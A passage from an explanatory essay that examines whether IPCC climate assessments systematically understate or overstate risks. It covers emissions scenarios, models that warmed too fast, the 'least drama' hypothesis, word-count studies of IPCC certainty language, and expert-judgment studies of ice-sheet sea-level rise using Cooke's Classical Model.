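Dropping the scenario also has a drawback, because Van Vuuren and colleagues cut the top of the range based on plausibility, which they call "a subjective judgment". They give no probabilities, acknowledge that the future could fall outside their range, and assume that climate damage does not itself change emissions. By Pielke's count, cumulative emissions in the High scenario fell by about a fifth between the draft and final versions, so "as high as plausible" is not a precise limit. The World Climate Research Programme, which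 oversees the modelling, also warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that the new High scenario, despite its lower emissions, could still bring more than 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves sensitive.

The much-criticised top figure of 59 cm in the 2007 sea-level table came from the A1FI emissions scenario, which has about the same warming as the scenario now judged implausible. The figure therefore combined very high emissions, which raised it, with too little ice loss, which lowered it.

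### Models that warmed too fast

Roughly a fifth of the models built for the Sixth Assessment Report had a climate sensitivity (the warming from doubled carbon dioxide) above 5°C, higher than that of any model in the previous generation. Much of the increase came from simulated clouds, especially over the Southern Ocean, that reflected less sunlight as the world warmed.

Many of the hottest models simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded. At least one also produced a world far colder than the geological evidence supports when researchers used it to simulate the last ice age.

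In earlier reports, the IPCC based its temperature ranges mostly on the spread of model projections. For the 2021 report, it first estimated climate sensitivity from physical understanding, the warming since the 19th century and ancient climates, then used that estimate and the observed warming to constrain the projections. Suppose seven of ten models reproduce the 0.6°C of warming observed over some past period and project 3°C more, while the other three simulate 0.9°C and project 4.5°C more. The plain average of the projections is 3.45°C. Multiplying each projection by the ratio of observed to simulated past warming lowers the average to 3°C.

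The IPCC concluded that climate sensitivity was likely between 2.5 and 4.0°C, and very likely between 2.0 and 5.0°C. If the tails are evenly split, the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C is 5% or less, although about a fifth of the models had sensitivities that high.

The IPCC narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013 to 2.5 to 4.0°C in 2021, and gave reasons that other scientists can check. A wish to reassure is a poor explanation for the lower top of the range, because the bottom rose by twice as much. But the method relies partly on past warming, which is a poor guide to future warming if cooling aerosols or an unusual pattern of ocean warming have hidden part of the climate's response so far. In that case, the assessors may have lowered the top too much.

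The correction also spread slowly. In 2022 Hausfather and several other climate scientists complained in *Nature* that impact researchers were still averaging all the models, including those that ran too hot. A study that did this under SSP5-8.5 and presented the result as the expected future exaggerated warming through both its models and its emissions scenario.

### Richard Tol's withdrawal

Richard Tol, an economist at the University of Sussex, was a coordinating lead author of the chapter on economic sectors in the 2014 impacts volume. That March, as governments met in Yokohama to approve the volume's summary, he told reporters he had taken his name off the summary. He said an early draft had described risks that people could manage through adaptation and development, but the later one was about "the four horsemen of the apocalypse". He remained an author of his chapter.

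Defenders of the summary replied that Tol was one dissenter in a large team, and that a document about risk has to dwell on bad outcomes. Bob Ward, of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, made a more damaging reply by pointing to errors in Tol's own survey of economic studies, which had shown net benefits from about 1°C of warming. Tol acknowledged that minus signs had gone missing from some estimates, so that losses appeared as gains, and published a correction in 2014. The IPCC removed from the chapter a sentence suggesting that moderate warming might be beneficial.

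Ward's point doesn't refute Tol's complaint about tone, which was about a different document. But the summary was hardly apocalyptic on Tol's subject. It put the cost of about 2°C of additional warming at 0.2 to 2.0% of annual income and added that losses were more likely than not to be larger. The 2007 sea-level summary also paired a modest number with a verbal warning.

### Do the working groups lean in opposite directions?

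After the glacier error, some physical scientists in Working Group I blamed "social and biological scientists" in Working Group II for sloppy work that had unfairly damaged their own reputation, according to Oneindia's *Climate scientists blast IPCC's 'sloppy' melting Himalayan glaciers error* (2010). If they were right about more than this one error, Working Group I could tend to understate risks while Working Group II tends to overstate them.

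Working Group I's tendency to understate mostly concerns ice. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, several researchers rejected the claim that scientists had underestimated climate change in general. Alexis Berg of Harvard University wrote that warming had matched projections, and that polar ice was melting faster than expected because scientists had known little about it and had made very cautious predictions. The IPCC's first temperature projection was, if anything, too high.

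The evidence on whether Working Group II overstates risks is mixed. The 2035 date, the African yields and the emphasis on harmful effects fit the idea that it does. But Hausfather and colleagues note that in the Sixth Assessment Report, Working Group II raised its estimate of the risk at a given level of warming in all five of its broad categories, called "reasons for concern". The earlier volumes may have understated these risks, or Working Group II may have become more alarmist, and comparing the reports can't show which.

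The groups' source material explains the pattern better than their temperament does. Both groups were weakest where research was thin. Working Group II has to cover every region and many kinds of harm, often with few peer-reviewed studies, and in 2007 it filled gaps with whatever it could find, even if that meant printing a poor number. Working Group I had models for most of its subject and gave no number for what the models could not handle. Nobody seems to have checked impact projections against outcomes, as researchers have done for temperature projections, and many impact projections lack the date, quantity and emission path needed for such a test.

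## The "least drama" hypothesis: proposed causes and attempts to measure them

A shortage of research may be enough to explain why one working group printed a bad number where another printed none. In *Climate change prediction*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer propose another cause. They argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one, because they regard restraint as part of good science. If they are right, the 2007 sea-level table was one example of this habit, and reports on other dangers will tend to understate them too.

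### From a one-sided record to a cause

The four authors reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with measurements and concluded that the projections had mostly been about right or too low. Besides evidence on sea level, they cite a committee of the US National Research Council, which wrote in 2009 that IPCC projections "may have been too conservative" on emissions, surface temperature and sea level. They also point to permafrost, the frozen ground of cold regions, which holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. As of 2009, no IPCC projection allowed for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release.

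Brysse and her co-authors then ask what could push errors in one direction. Hansen (2007), in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, had suggested that scientists can stay in a comfort zone where they need not worry about saying something slightly wrong. The economist Ross Garnaut, who reviewed climate policy for Australia, thought that they dislike straying far from their colleagues' average view. Brysse and her co-authors reply that neither motive explains why errors would lean one way, since people who fear only being wrong should overestimate and underestimate about equally. They conclude that scientists must fear over-prediction more than under-prediction. Hansen had come close to saying this in a later book, where he wrote that the fear of crying wolf is more immediate than the fear of fiddling while Rome burns.

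They attribute that fear to the culture of science. The sociologist Robert Merton described a norm of "organized skepticism" among scientists, and Brysse and her colleagues add dispassion, moderation and self-control. A claim that the ice sheets may fall apart provokes emotion, which most scientists feel has no place in their work. Scientists who make such a claim also risk their standing among peers, even if no outsider hears it.

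Statistical convention has a similar slant. Scientists habitually guard against false alarms (Type 1 errors) more than against failures to detect real effects (Type 2 errors), and the paper quotes a view among statisticians that a Type 2 error is only a missed opportunity. Suppose researchers test 100 possible dangers, 20 of them real, with a method that flags 5% of the false ones and 60% of the real ones. They raise 4 false alarms and miss 8 real dangers. A stricter method that flags 1% of the false ones and 40% of the real ones cuts the false alarms to about 1 but raises the misses to 12. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

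This step is weaker than it looks, because demanding more evidence for surprising claims protects whatever scientists already believe. It would also hold back surprising good news, such as a finding that doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by only 1°C. The hypothesis holds only if scientists demand more evidence for alarming findings than for equally surprising reassuring ones. The four authors acknowledge this problem and respond that if scientists were equally skeptical of high and low results, past errors would fall on both sides. The case that scientists lean toward understatement therefore rests almost entirely on the tally of past projections.

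They do have one example from outside climate science. In the 1980s and 1990s geologists argued over whether a giant meteorite killed the dinosaurs. Many resisted the idea, although it had no obvious political consequences and no industry had a stake in it. Anthony Hallam, a leading opponent, wrote in 1981 that it was "intuitively more satisfying" to look for causes among familiar phenomena. The paleontologist Dale Russell said that his colleagues preferred the explanation that caused the least astonishment. This preference dated from the mid-19th century, when geologists began to associate sudden catastrophes with miracles and the clergy, and to treat gradual change as the scientific default.

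The dinosaur case is good evidence that scientists can resist a dramatic idea without outside pressure. But the meteorite idea was unfamiliar as well as dramatic, so it is unclear how much of the resistance was due to drama. The debate was also among individual researchers about the distant past, and involved neither a forecast nor a committee.

Outside attacks give scientists a reason to understate risks. Critics like to quote the climate scientist Stephen Schneider telling colleagues to "offer up scary scenarios", and leave out the end of the passage, where he hoped that scientists could be both effective and honest. Brysse and her colleagues doubt that such attacks are the main reason, since the IPCC recruits worldwide and the worst attacks were American. They think the attacks matter because they reinforce scientists' existing inclination to understate. They also suspect that women may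 hold back more than men, because colleagues are quicker to dismiss a woman who seems emotional, but they leave this for later research.

Finally, the four authors suggest that the habit is stronger in assessment teams than in people working alone. Their evidence is that the 2007 sea-level figures were in the tens of centimetres, while several individual scientists soon afterwards published estimates of up to 2 m. However, researchers who publish a new sea-level estimate right after a disputed report are not a random sample of experts. Isolating the effect of the group would require comparing the same experts' answers when they work alone and then together.

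### Reticence, or disagreement?

Hansen's evidence for reticence comes mostly from his own experience. When carmakers sued California's air regulator, their lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that sea level would probably rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't, although glaciologists had seemed deeply concerned in conversations and emails with him. He also recalled John Mercer, who warned in 1978 that West Antarctic ice could disintegrate. Scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed to Hansen to gain authority and have more success winning research money. After Hansen's own 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group.

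Hansen's best evidence is a story from the late 1980s, since it records what other people said. At a meeting in Amherst, Massachusetts, climate scientists told the reporter Richard Kerr that a secret ballot would show most of them thought greenhouse warming had probably begun. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves. He was right about the warming, and most of them apparently agreed in private.

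The ice-sheet case is less clear, since glaciologists may have kept quiet because they disagreed. As an illustration, Hansen supposed that ice sheets add 1 cm to sea level in 2005–2015 and that the amount doubles every decade, for a total of about 5 m by 2095. A year later, Pfeffer's team judged anything above 2 m physically untenable. Hansen admitted that he could not prove his doubling time and did not see how to prove reticence.

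He did not ask the IPCC to change, either. He wrote that its caution made its conclusions authoritative and was probably unavoidable in a document that so many countries have to accept. Instead, he wanted the US National Academy of Sciences to write a separate, plain-language report on the ice sheets.

### Criticism from one side

*Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (Freudenburg and Muselli, 2010) proposed a mechanism that doesn't require scientists to share a temperament. If an industry hires capable experts to attack every finding that a danger is serious, and nobody attacks the reassuring findings as hard, more mistakes will remain in the reassuring findings. Scientists who try to be fair to both sides will then give too much weight to the less tested one, and the consensus will understate the danger without anyone intending it.

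The idea came from Paul Hirt's work on logging in American public forests. Industry and the US Forest Service favoured research that found high levels of logging were sustainable, and challenged research that did not. The accepted estimates of sustainable logging were more than twice as high as later work could support.

To test the idea on climate, Freudenburg and Muselli asked whether new findings tended to be worse or better than the consensus of the day. They took their sample from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* so that critics could not dismiss it as the IPCC's own choice. An earlier study had found that most climate stories in these newspapers presented settled science as still in dispute. Freudenburg and Muselli searched the two coldest and two hottest months of each year, when editors find the subject most topical, and kept only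 articles about new scientific results.

| Years | Worse than expected | Roughly as expected | Less bad than expected | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 89 | 13 | 4 | 106 |
| 2008 | 28 | 2 | 1 | 31 |
| Total | 117 | 15 | 5 | 137 |

The ratio of worse to better is 23 to 1. News selection explains some of this imbalance, since "worse than scientists thought" is an easier headline than "slightly less bad". If these newspapers were five times as likely to report a worsening as an improvement, the underlying ratio would still be nearly 5 to 1, but nobody knows how large the correction should be.

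The newspapers' known slant may support Freudenburg and Muselli's argument less than they hoped. As they explain, the "in dispute" framing came largely from policy stories, in which reporters balanced one political source against another. Science reporters, who quote other scientists, wrote most articles of the kind in the sample, and there is no strong reason to expect those reporters to play down bad news.

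Even a perfect count would show only that the consensus lagged behind the evidence. To show that one-sided criticism caused the lag, someone would have to compare fields that face organised opponents with fields that don't. The two researchers called their results an initial test and asked readers to treat them with caution.

### Speaking with one voice

*Discerning Experts* (2019), a book by the "least drama" paper's four authors and three others, examines assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. It puts more weight than the paper did on assessors' wish to speak with one voice. Assessors worry that officials will mistake disagreement for ignorance and use it as a reason to delay action, so they look for statements that everyone can accept.

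Suppose nine of ten glaciologists think that ice will add 10 to 40 cm to sea level, and the tenth thinks it could add 150 cm. All ten accept that 10 to 40 cm is possible, but only one accepts 150 cm, so the agreed range stops at 40 cm. This can happen even if none of them dislikes drama, because a range limited to what everyone accepts leaves out whichever end is in dispute, which for ice sheets is usually the high one.

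In the acid-rain case, Congress set up a ten-year research programme in 1980, at a cost of roughly half a billion dollars. Many scientists criticised the summary of its 1987 interim report for playing down the damage. In 1990 Congress passed a law to cut sulphur emissions before the programme had delivered its final assessment. Politics explains the interim summary's apparently muted wording at least as well as scientific restraint does, because the programme answered to the Reagan administration, which opposed new controls. The lateness of the final report is a separate failure, which the IPCC also risks with its five-to-seven-year cycle.

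The West Antarctic case fits the book's theme less well, because the IPCC authors interviewed about it described ways they tried to agree but no pressure to do so.

### Other explanations for the same errors

Reports can err in one direction because they lag behind the evidence. Suppose the evidence will eventually support an estimate of 100 cm, and each new report moves halfway from the last published figure to that one. A series that starts at 50 cm continues with 75 and 88. Every report is too low, even if no author meant to play down the risk. Literature deadlines cause this kind of lag, and so does anchoring to earlier estimates, which *Climate change prediction* discusses. So the objection to Garnaut, that caution about straying from the norm cannot bias reports in one direction, holds only when the evidence is not changing.

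If reports understate risks because they lag the evidence, rather than because they avoid drama, they should be too alarming for a while after the news improves. Something like this happened with emissions, where researchers kept using RCP8.5 as the expected future after coal use had levelled off. The IPCC did not create RCP8.5, but the same community was slow to adopt a less dramatic view.

Missing processes fit the record even better. Models leave out what scientists cannot yet represent, and for ice sheets and permafrost the missing processes mostly add harm. If these gaps caused the errors, the errors should appear where the gaps are, and they do. Sea-level projections were too low because of ice, while temperature projections were about right. The least drama hypothesis does not easily explain that contrast. Opponents have attacked the claim of warming hardest, and Santer's ordeal was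 over attributing it to humans, so if fear of attack or distaste for alarm had shaped the numbers, temperature projections should be the most understated.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that temperature models leave little room for judgment, and that temperament matters only where experts have to guess. This amendment is reasonable, but it limits the hypothesis to poorly modelled risks, where few outcomes are available to check it.

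The choice of cases also matters. The 2013 paper's comparisons share much of their data, as it acknowledges for two of them. It counts emissions that followed the high-end scenarios as a sign of underestimation, a reading that has held up poorly. Its hurricane example, if anything, suggests overstatement. In 2007 the IPCC judged it "more likely than not" that humans had contributed to stronger storms, but three years later ten experts with varied views found it uncertain whether past changes exceeded natural variation. The paper's main text never mentions the mistaken 2035 glacier date, although it cites the InterAcademy Council review that followed the error. The omission is defensible because the paper mostly concerns Working Group I, but a claim about "scientists" in general needs evidence from the other volumes too.

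Consensus can also lower an estimate even when a committee treats both extremes alike. For example, five equally credible estimates of sea-level rise of 30, 40, 50, 70 and 160 cm would average 70 cm. If the committee drops the lowest and highest as outliers, the average falls to 53 cm. It falls only because the long tail is on the harmful side.

Brysse and her colleagues say that consensus tends to avoid dramatic outcomes in particular, rather than high and low outliers equally. One test is whether assessments also leave out low outliers. In 2007 the IPCC left two alternative assumptions about ice flow out of its sea-level table, one that lowered the total and one that raised it. That looks like equal treatment, although the summary did mention the increase in its text.

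Judith Curry draws a different lesson from the same episode. She thinks the problem with consensus is overconfidence, which can err in either direction and is endemic to the IPCC process. Curry found no misconduct in the writing of the 2007 chapter, but she thinks it should have included every plausible scenario, including rough calculations and extrapolations from the past, with a verbal judgment of likelihood where possible. She also wants each report to state where uncertainty has grown since the last one. *No consensus on consensus* develops her view that real disagreement is more common in climate science than the IPCC's confidence ratings suggest.

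Her remedy for West Antarctica is nearly the same as Oppenheimer's. They disagree about everything else, because if consensus breeds false confidence, the IPCC's firmer claims about warming are as suspect as its reassuring ones. Some support for her view comes from a study by O'Reilly and colleagues, which she largely agrees with. The extracts on her blog cite Simon Shackley's observation that IPCC writing teams tend to close ranks when outsiders criticise them. Criticism might therefore make a team more confident, whereas Brysse and her colleagues expect it to make a team more timid. The 2001 judgment that major West Antarctic ice loss was "very unlikely" fits both accounts, since it was overconfident and reassuring, but the 1990 temperature projection was too high, which fits only the false-confidence account.

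### What researchers have counted

A few researchers have tried to measure caution directly in the text. In 2008, the climatologist James Risbey checked whether words such as "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible" in climate writing matched the findings they described, and judged that they did. His study addresses the charge of alarmism, but it could not detect alarming findings that writers had described too mildly.

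*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,191 uses of the IPCC's own certainty terms in the Working Group I volume of the Fifth Assessment Report, of which 1,979 expressed confidence and 1,212 likelihood. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", the weaker grades. The strongest grades did not exceed 8% in any part of the report. The researchers called this tone "remarkably conservative" compared with the overwhelming agreement that humans are changing the climate.

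That comparison mixes agreement about the cause of warming with confidence in specific findings. Scientists can agree almost unanimously that humans are warming the planet and still have medium confidence in how rainfall will change in one region. Whether the IPCC's wording is too cautious depends on how often its statements prove true. If nearly everything it called "likely" turned out to be right, the IPCC would have understated what it knew, but the study did not look at outcomes.

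The count also doesn't measure direction, because Herrando-Pérez and colleagues pooled opposite terms, scoring "very unlikely" the same as "very likely". For example, the 2013 report called a climate sensitivity above 6°C very unlikely, and that reassurance about extreme warming makes the report score as more certain and so less conservative. Flinders University's press release, *IPCC undersells climate ’emergency’* (2019), went much further than the count allows when it said the wording means that the threats are much greater than the reports suggest.

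In the study, average confidence in the governments' summary was 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and average likelihood was 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. The averages for the chapters and the other summaries all lay between 3.1 and 3.5. So the text that governments approve line by line was worded no more cautiously than the text they did not debate. Governments could still have removed whole findings, which a count of the surviving words would not show.

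In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) studied how approval changes the summaries. They found that IPCC summaries were about as readable as other professionally edited assessments. Approval made some summaries easier to read, but not others. The researchers also followed one summary through every stage of revision. Most of the changes linked to government comments came before the final session, when the scientists revised the draft for clarity, rigour and explanation. Changes made during the session had more to do with policy relevance, the range of examples and nuances of expert judgment.

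None of these categories records whether a change made a risk sound smaller. Chris Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired Working Group II, according to Carnegie Science, and he had already praised the approval sessions in print. His background is a reason to want a second study by outsiders, though not to doubt the counts.

Journalists have been more critical. According to Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find*, delegates from countries that produce fossil fuels and meat lobbied to weaken or remove references to the environmental damage both cause, and to add support for capturing carbon dioxide from smokestacks. Some of the changes they won reportedly contradicted the scientific evidence, although the IPCC's rules should have prevented this. The scholarly chapter *governmental approval* argues that governments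 can sometimes make the reports less useful for policy.

These accounts are compatible with the findings of Mach and colleagues. Hundreds of edits can be harmless while three or four remove what some government most wanted gone, and sorting edits by type will not identify those few. The disputed passages, like the line on fossil fuels that Finland wanted, concern causes and remedies, not extreme outcomes. The nearest case involving extreme outcomes is the German delegation's failed attempt to add a warning to the 2007 summary that sea-level rise might be underestimated.

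In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Florian Jehn and colleagues counted how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming and compared the counts with how probable each level was. Warming of 3°C and above was mentioned far less often than its probability would justify. Their follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), found that more recent reports had shifted their focus further toward warming of 2°C and below.

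Governments deliberately caused some of that shift. In the 2015 Paris Agreement they adopted limits of 1.5 and 2°C and asked the IPCC for a special report on the lower one, and researchers followed. A mention of 1.5°C may also refer to the target rather than an expected climate. But the gap matters for anyone planning for the worst, because damage probably rises faster than temperature. If 4°C of warming had a 10% chance and did five times the harm of 2°C, a tenth of a report's pages would still be too few for it.

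Brysse and her colleagues had noticed a similar gap in 2013. One very large set of simulations gave a nearly 5% chance of a climate sensitivity above 8°C, yet the 2007 report did little to explore the consequences, and the most thorough study of severe impacts stopped at 4°C of warming. The 2007 report's caution about the sensitivity estimate has held up well, since the IPCC's 2021 range leaves very little room for a value that high.

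## Ice-sheet experts questioned individually, compared with the IPCC's ranges

Questioning scientists individually and comparing their answers with the IPCC's published ranges comes closer to showing what the reports' authors privately expected than counting words in the reports can. For sea level, the individual answers are higher, especially at the upper end, which fits Jonathan Shanklin's remark about scientists' best guesses. It is harder to tell whether the IPCC was too low or the experts were too high.

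### How Cooke's method combines experts

In structured expert judgment, researchers question experts individually and combine the answers by a stated rule. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known rule in the 1980s. He called it the Classical Model because it treats each expert like a hypothesis in a classical statistical test. Analysts have used it for nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and the spread of disease.

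The researchers first ask each expert test questions from the expert's own field, to which only the researchers know the answers. One question asked for the average gain or loss of ice on Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009–10. For each question the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, meaning that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 5% chance of being above the highest. These numbers divide the scale into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers over many questions fall into the intervals in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

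The calibration score measures how far an expert's record departs from those proportions. Call the expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares observed over N questions s₁ to s₄. The mismatch is

D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

D is zero for a perfect match. The calibration score C is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × D. C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

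An expert could calibrate well by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the researchers draw a scale just wide enough to hold every expert's answers and the true value, with a 10% margin at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of that scale covered by the expert's four intervals, the information score is

I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

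averaged over the questions. The expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below a chosen cut-off.

Suppose two glaciologists answer 20 test questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Expert A always answers 30, 50 and 70. Expert B is more confident and always answers 40, 50 and 60.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
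| Mismatch D | 0 | 0.154 |
| Calibration score C | 1 | 0.105 |
| Information score I | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Weight | 82% | 18% |

B's ranges are half as wide, which doubles B's information score. But they contain the true answer only 14 times out of 20, when they should contain it 18 times, and the higher information score doesn't make up for the misses.

Both experts then estimate how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100. For the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, A answers 10, 30 and 90 cm, and B answers 10, 20 and 40 cm. The method spreads each expert's probability evenly between these percentiles, then averages the two experts' probabilities using their weights, 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B. A gives a 42.5% chance of more than 40 cm and B gives 5%, so the pooled chance is about 36% (0.82 × 0.425 + 0.18 × 0.05). The pooled percentiles are 10, 28 and 89 cm.

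If A and B are equally credible, the 95th percentile of their combined distribution is about 85 cm. Averaging their separate 95th percentiles, 90 cm and 40 cm, would give 65 cm, but the chance of more than 65 cm is about 13%, not 5%. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, call averaging percentiles "a common students' mistake". It weakens the warning from any expert who gives serious weight to a high value.

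### Two studies of the ice sheets

Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleague Willy Aspinall applied the method to Greenland and Antarctica in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (2013). They invited 26 leading experts. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. The experts estimated how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising sea level in 2100 under the warming they themselves expected, about 3.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

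The pooled median was 5.4 mm a year from all the ice, with a 5% chance of 17.6 mm or more. To turn this rate into a total, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that it would climb steadily from 0.9 mm a year in 2010. Over 90 years the rounded figures give

(0.9 + 5.4) / 2 × 90 ≈ 284 mm

The experts Bamber and Aspinall questioned gave a median of 29 cm for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. The IPCC's 2007 report had projected no net contribution from the ice sheets, even in its warmest scenario. After adding expanding seawater and glaciers, Bamber and Aspinall put the total rise at 33 to 132 cm. Their median total was still about 35% lower than that of a comparable semi-empirical projection, so the experts' estimates were not among the highest published.

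The pooled distribution barely changed between the 2010 and 2012 rounds, but the experts became more worried about West Antarctica, whose pooled upper limit rose from 10.5 to 16.9 mm a year while its central value did not change. They were unsure whether the recent ice loss was a lasting trend or natural variation, and their weighted average probability of a lasting trend rose from 34% to 50%.

The study's weak point was that it tested experts on only four questions. An expert would still get a calibration score of about 0.25 if one true answer fell below their 90% range, one fell above it, and two fell inside it, one on each side of the expert's median. With the same proportions over 16 questions, the score would be about 0.001. Four questions are too few to distinguish an overconfident expert from an unlucky one, and Bamber and Aspinall wrote that they would have liked more.

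The next study used 16. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought together 22 experts in early 2018, 13 in Washington and nine near London. The researchers included Cooke, Aspinall and Michael Oppenheimer, who had urged the IPCC in 2007 to draw on the judgments of individual experts. At each two-day workshop the experts discussed the questions together, then spent six to eight hours answering alone. On the second day they saw the first pooled results and could revise their answers, but few did.

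The experts gave percentiles for snowfall, meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea, for each ice sheet, in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They did so for two warming paths, one levelling off in 2100 at 2°C above pre-industrial levels and the other at 5°C. Because the researchers fixed the temperatures, the answers reflect only the experts' views about ice, not their views about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide.

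Only eight experts scored above the cut-off of 0.01, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. Calibration scores varied by seven orders of magnitude and information scores by a factor of three, so nobody could gain much weight by giving narrow ranges. Cooke's method can also pick the cut-off that gives the best combined score, which would have left two experts and a somewhat narrower range. Bamber and colleagues sensibly kept all eight so that both workshops were represented, but the published tail is a little longer than the best-scoring cut-off would have given.

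With 2°C of warming, the pooled median for the three ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 26 cm and the 95th percentile was 81 cm. With 5°C, the figures were 51 and 178 cm. Bamber and colleagues then added other researchers' projections for seawater, glaciers and water stored on land, which gave a 90% range of 62 to 238 cm for the total rise by 2100 under the 5°C path. GlobalMass' *Plain language summary* gives the chance of passing 2 m as 5%, but 5% is the chance of passing 238 cm. Interpolating between the study's percentiles puts the chance of passing 2 m at roughly one in ten.

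### How links between ice sheets lengthen the tail

As with the 2007 ranges, the upper end of a total depends on whether its parts tend to be large together. Suppose two ice sheets each have a 5% chance of adding more than 50 cm to sea level. If they are independent, the chance that both do is 1 in 400. If the second has a 40% chance of passing 50 cm when the first does, the chance is 1 in 50. This dependence makes extreme totals much more common but hardly changes the likely outcomes.

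In 2013 Bamber and Aspinall chose the strength of the links themselves, such as a correlation of 0.7 between Greenland and West Antarctica. In 2018 the researchers asked the experts instead. One question was how likely Greenland's runoff would be to exceed its 95th percentile if its ice discharge had exceeded its 95th percentile. The answer would be 5% if the two were unrelated. The experts answered separately for the median, because a link can be weak in ordinary conditions and strong in extreme ones. For example, two glaciers may respond to local weather most of the time, but a very large loss from one would suggest warming widespread enough to affect the other too.

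Standard software usually represents the links between uncertain quantities with a bell-curve model, in which those links always fade at the extremes. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a later paper on the ice-sheet study, warns that such simplifications can make extreme outcomes look less likely than they are.

The effect is clearest in the estimates for 2300 with 5°C of warming. Adding up the three ice sheets' 95th percentiles gives 1,208 cm, but that would be the 95th percentile of the total only if the ice sheets always reached their extremes together. If the ice sheets were independent, it would be 823 cm. With the links between ice sheets that the experts described, it is 966 cm. Over the whole study, these links raised estimates by about 15%.

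Antarctica accounts for most of the sea-level rise from ice sheets in the worst outcomes. With 5°C of warming, the ice sheets add 67 cm by 2100 when averaged over all outcomes, and Greenland contributes 33 cm of that. In the worst tenth of outcomes, the average is 194 cm, with 60 cm from Greenland, 95 cm from West Antarctica and 39 cm from East Antarctica.

### Comparing like percentiles

Bamber and colleagues wrote that 2 m is more than twice the IPCC's upper value from 2013, which was 98 cm. That is correct, but the comparison mixes two kinds of bound. Their 2 m falls within a 90% range, while 98 cm is the top of the IPCC's likely range, which they read as the 83rd percentile. The table compares the same percentiles, in centimetres of rise by 2100, and assumes that the IPCC's likely range leaves a 17% probability on each side.

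| Estimate for strong warming | 17th | Median | 83rd | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets: IPCC 2013 | 6 | 19 | 35 | none given |
| Ice sheets: Bamber and colleagues | 22 | 51 | 112 | 178 |
| All sources: IPCC 2013 | 52 | about 70 | 98 | none given |
| All sources: Bamber and colleagues | 79 | 111 | 174 | 238 |

On a like-for-like basis, the upper figure from the workshops is 1.8 times the IPCC's. For the ice sheets, the gap at the 83rd percentile is 77 cm. The experts' higher median accounts for 32 cm of it. The other 45 cm, nearly 60% of the gap, arises because the experts' 83rd percentile is 61 cm above their median, while the IPCC's is 16 cm above its median. For sea level as a whole, the higher median and the wider upper range each account for about half of the gap.

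The two rows are for slightly different amounts of warming. The IPCC figures are for RCP8.5, which warms the world by an average of 4.3°C in 2081–2100, compared with 4.5°C on the workshops' path. After adjusting for this, Bamber and colleagues put their 83rd percentile for the ice sheets at 94 cm, still almost three times the IPCC's figure. For low emissions, most of the disagreement is about the tail. The adjusted medians differ by only 8 cm, but the 83rd percentile is 51 cm for Bamber and colleagues and 25 cm for the IPCC.

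The table has no 95th percentile for the IPCC because the 2013 report did not give one. Its summary cited "insufficient evidence to evaluate the probability of specific levels above the assessed likely range". A bell curve fitted to the IPCC's median and upper bound would put the 95th percentile near 120 cm, but the IPCC did not specify a bell curve.

Benjamin Horton, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues put simpler questions to more people in *Expert assessment of sea-level rise by AD 2100 and AD 2300* (2014). They listed the 500 scientists who had published the most papers on sea level since 2007 and found e-mail addresses for 360 of them. In November 2012 they invited those 360 to estimate the total rise under two scenarios. Of the 131 who took part, 90 gave usable answers. The others left the form blank or contradicted themselves, for example by calling a 1 m rise more probable than a 0.8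 m rise. The researchers asked no test questions and weighted every answer equally.

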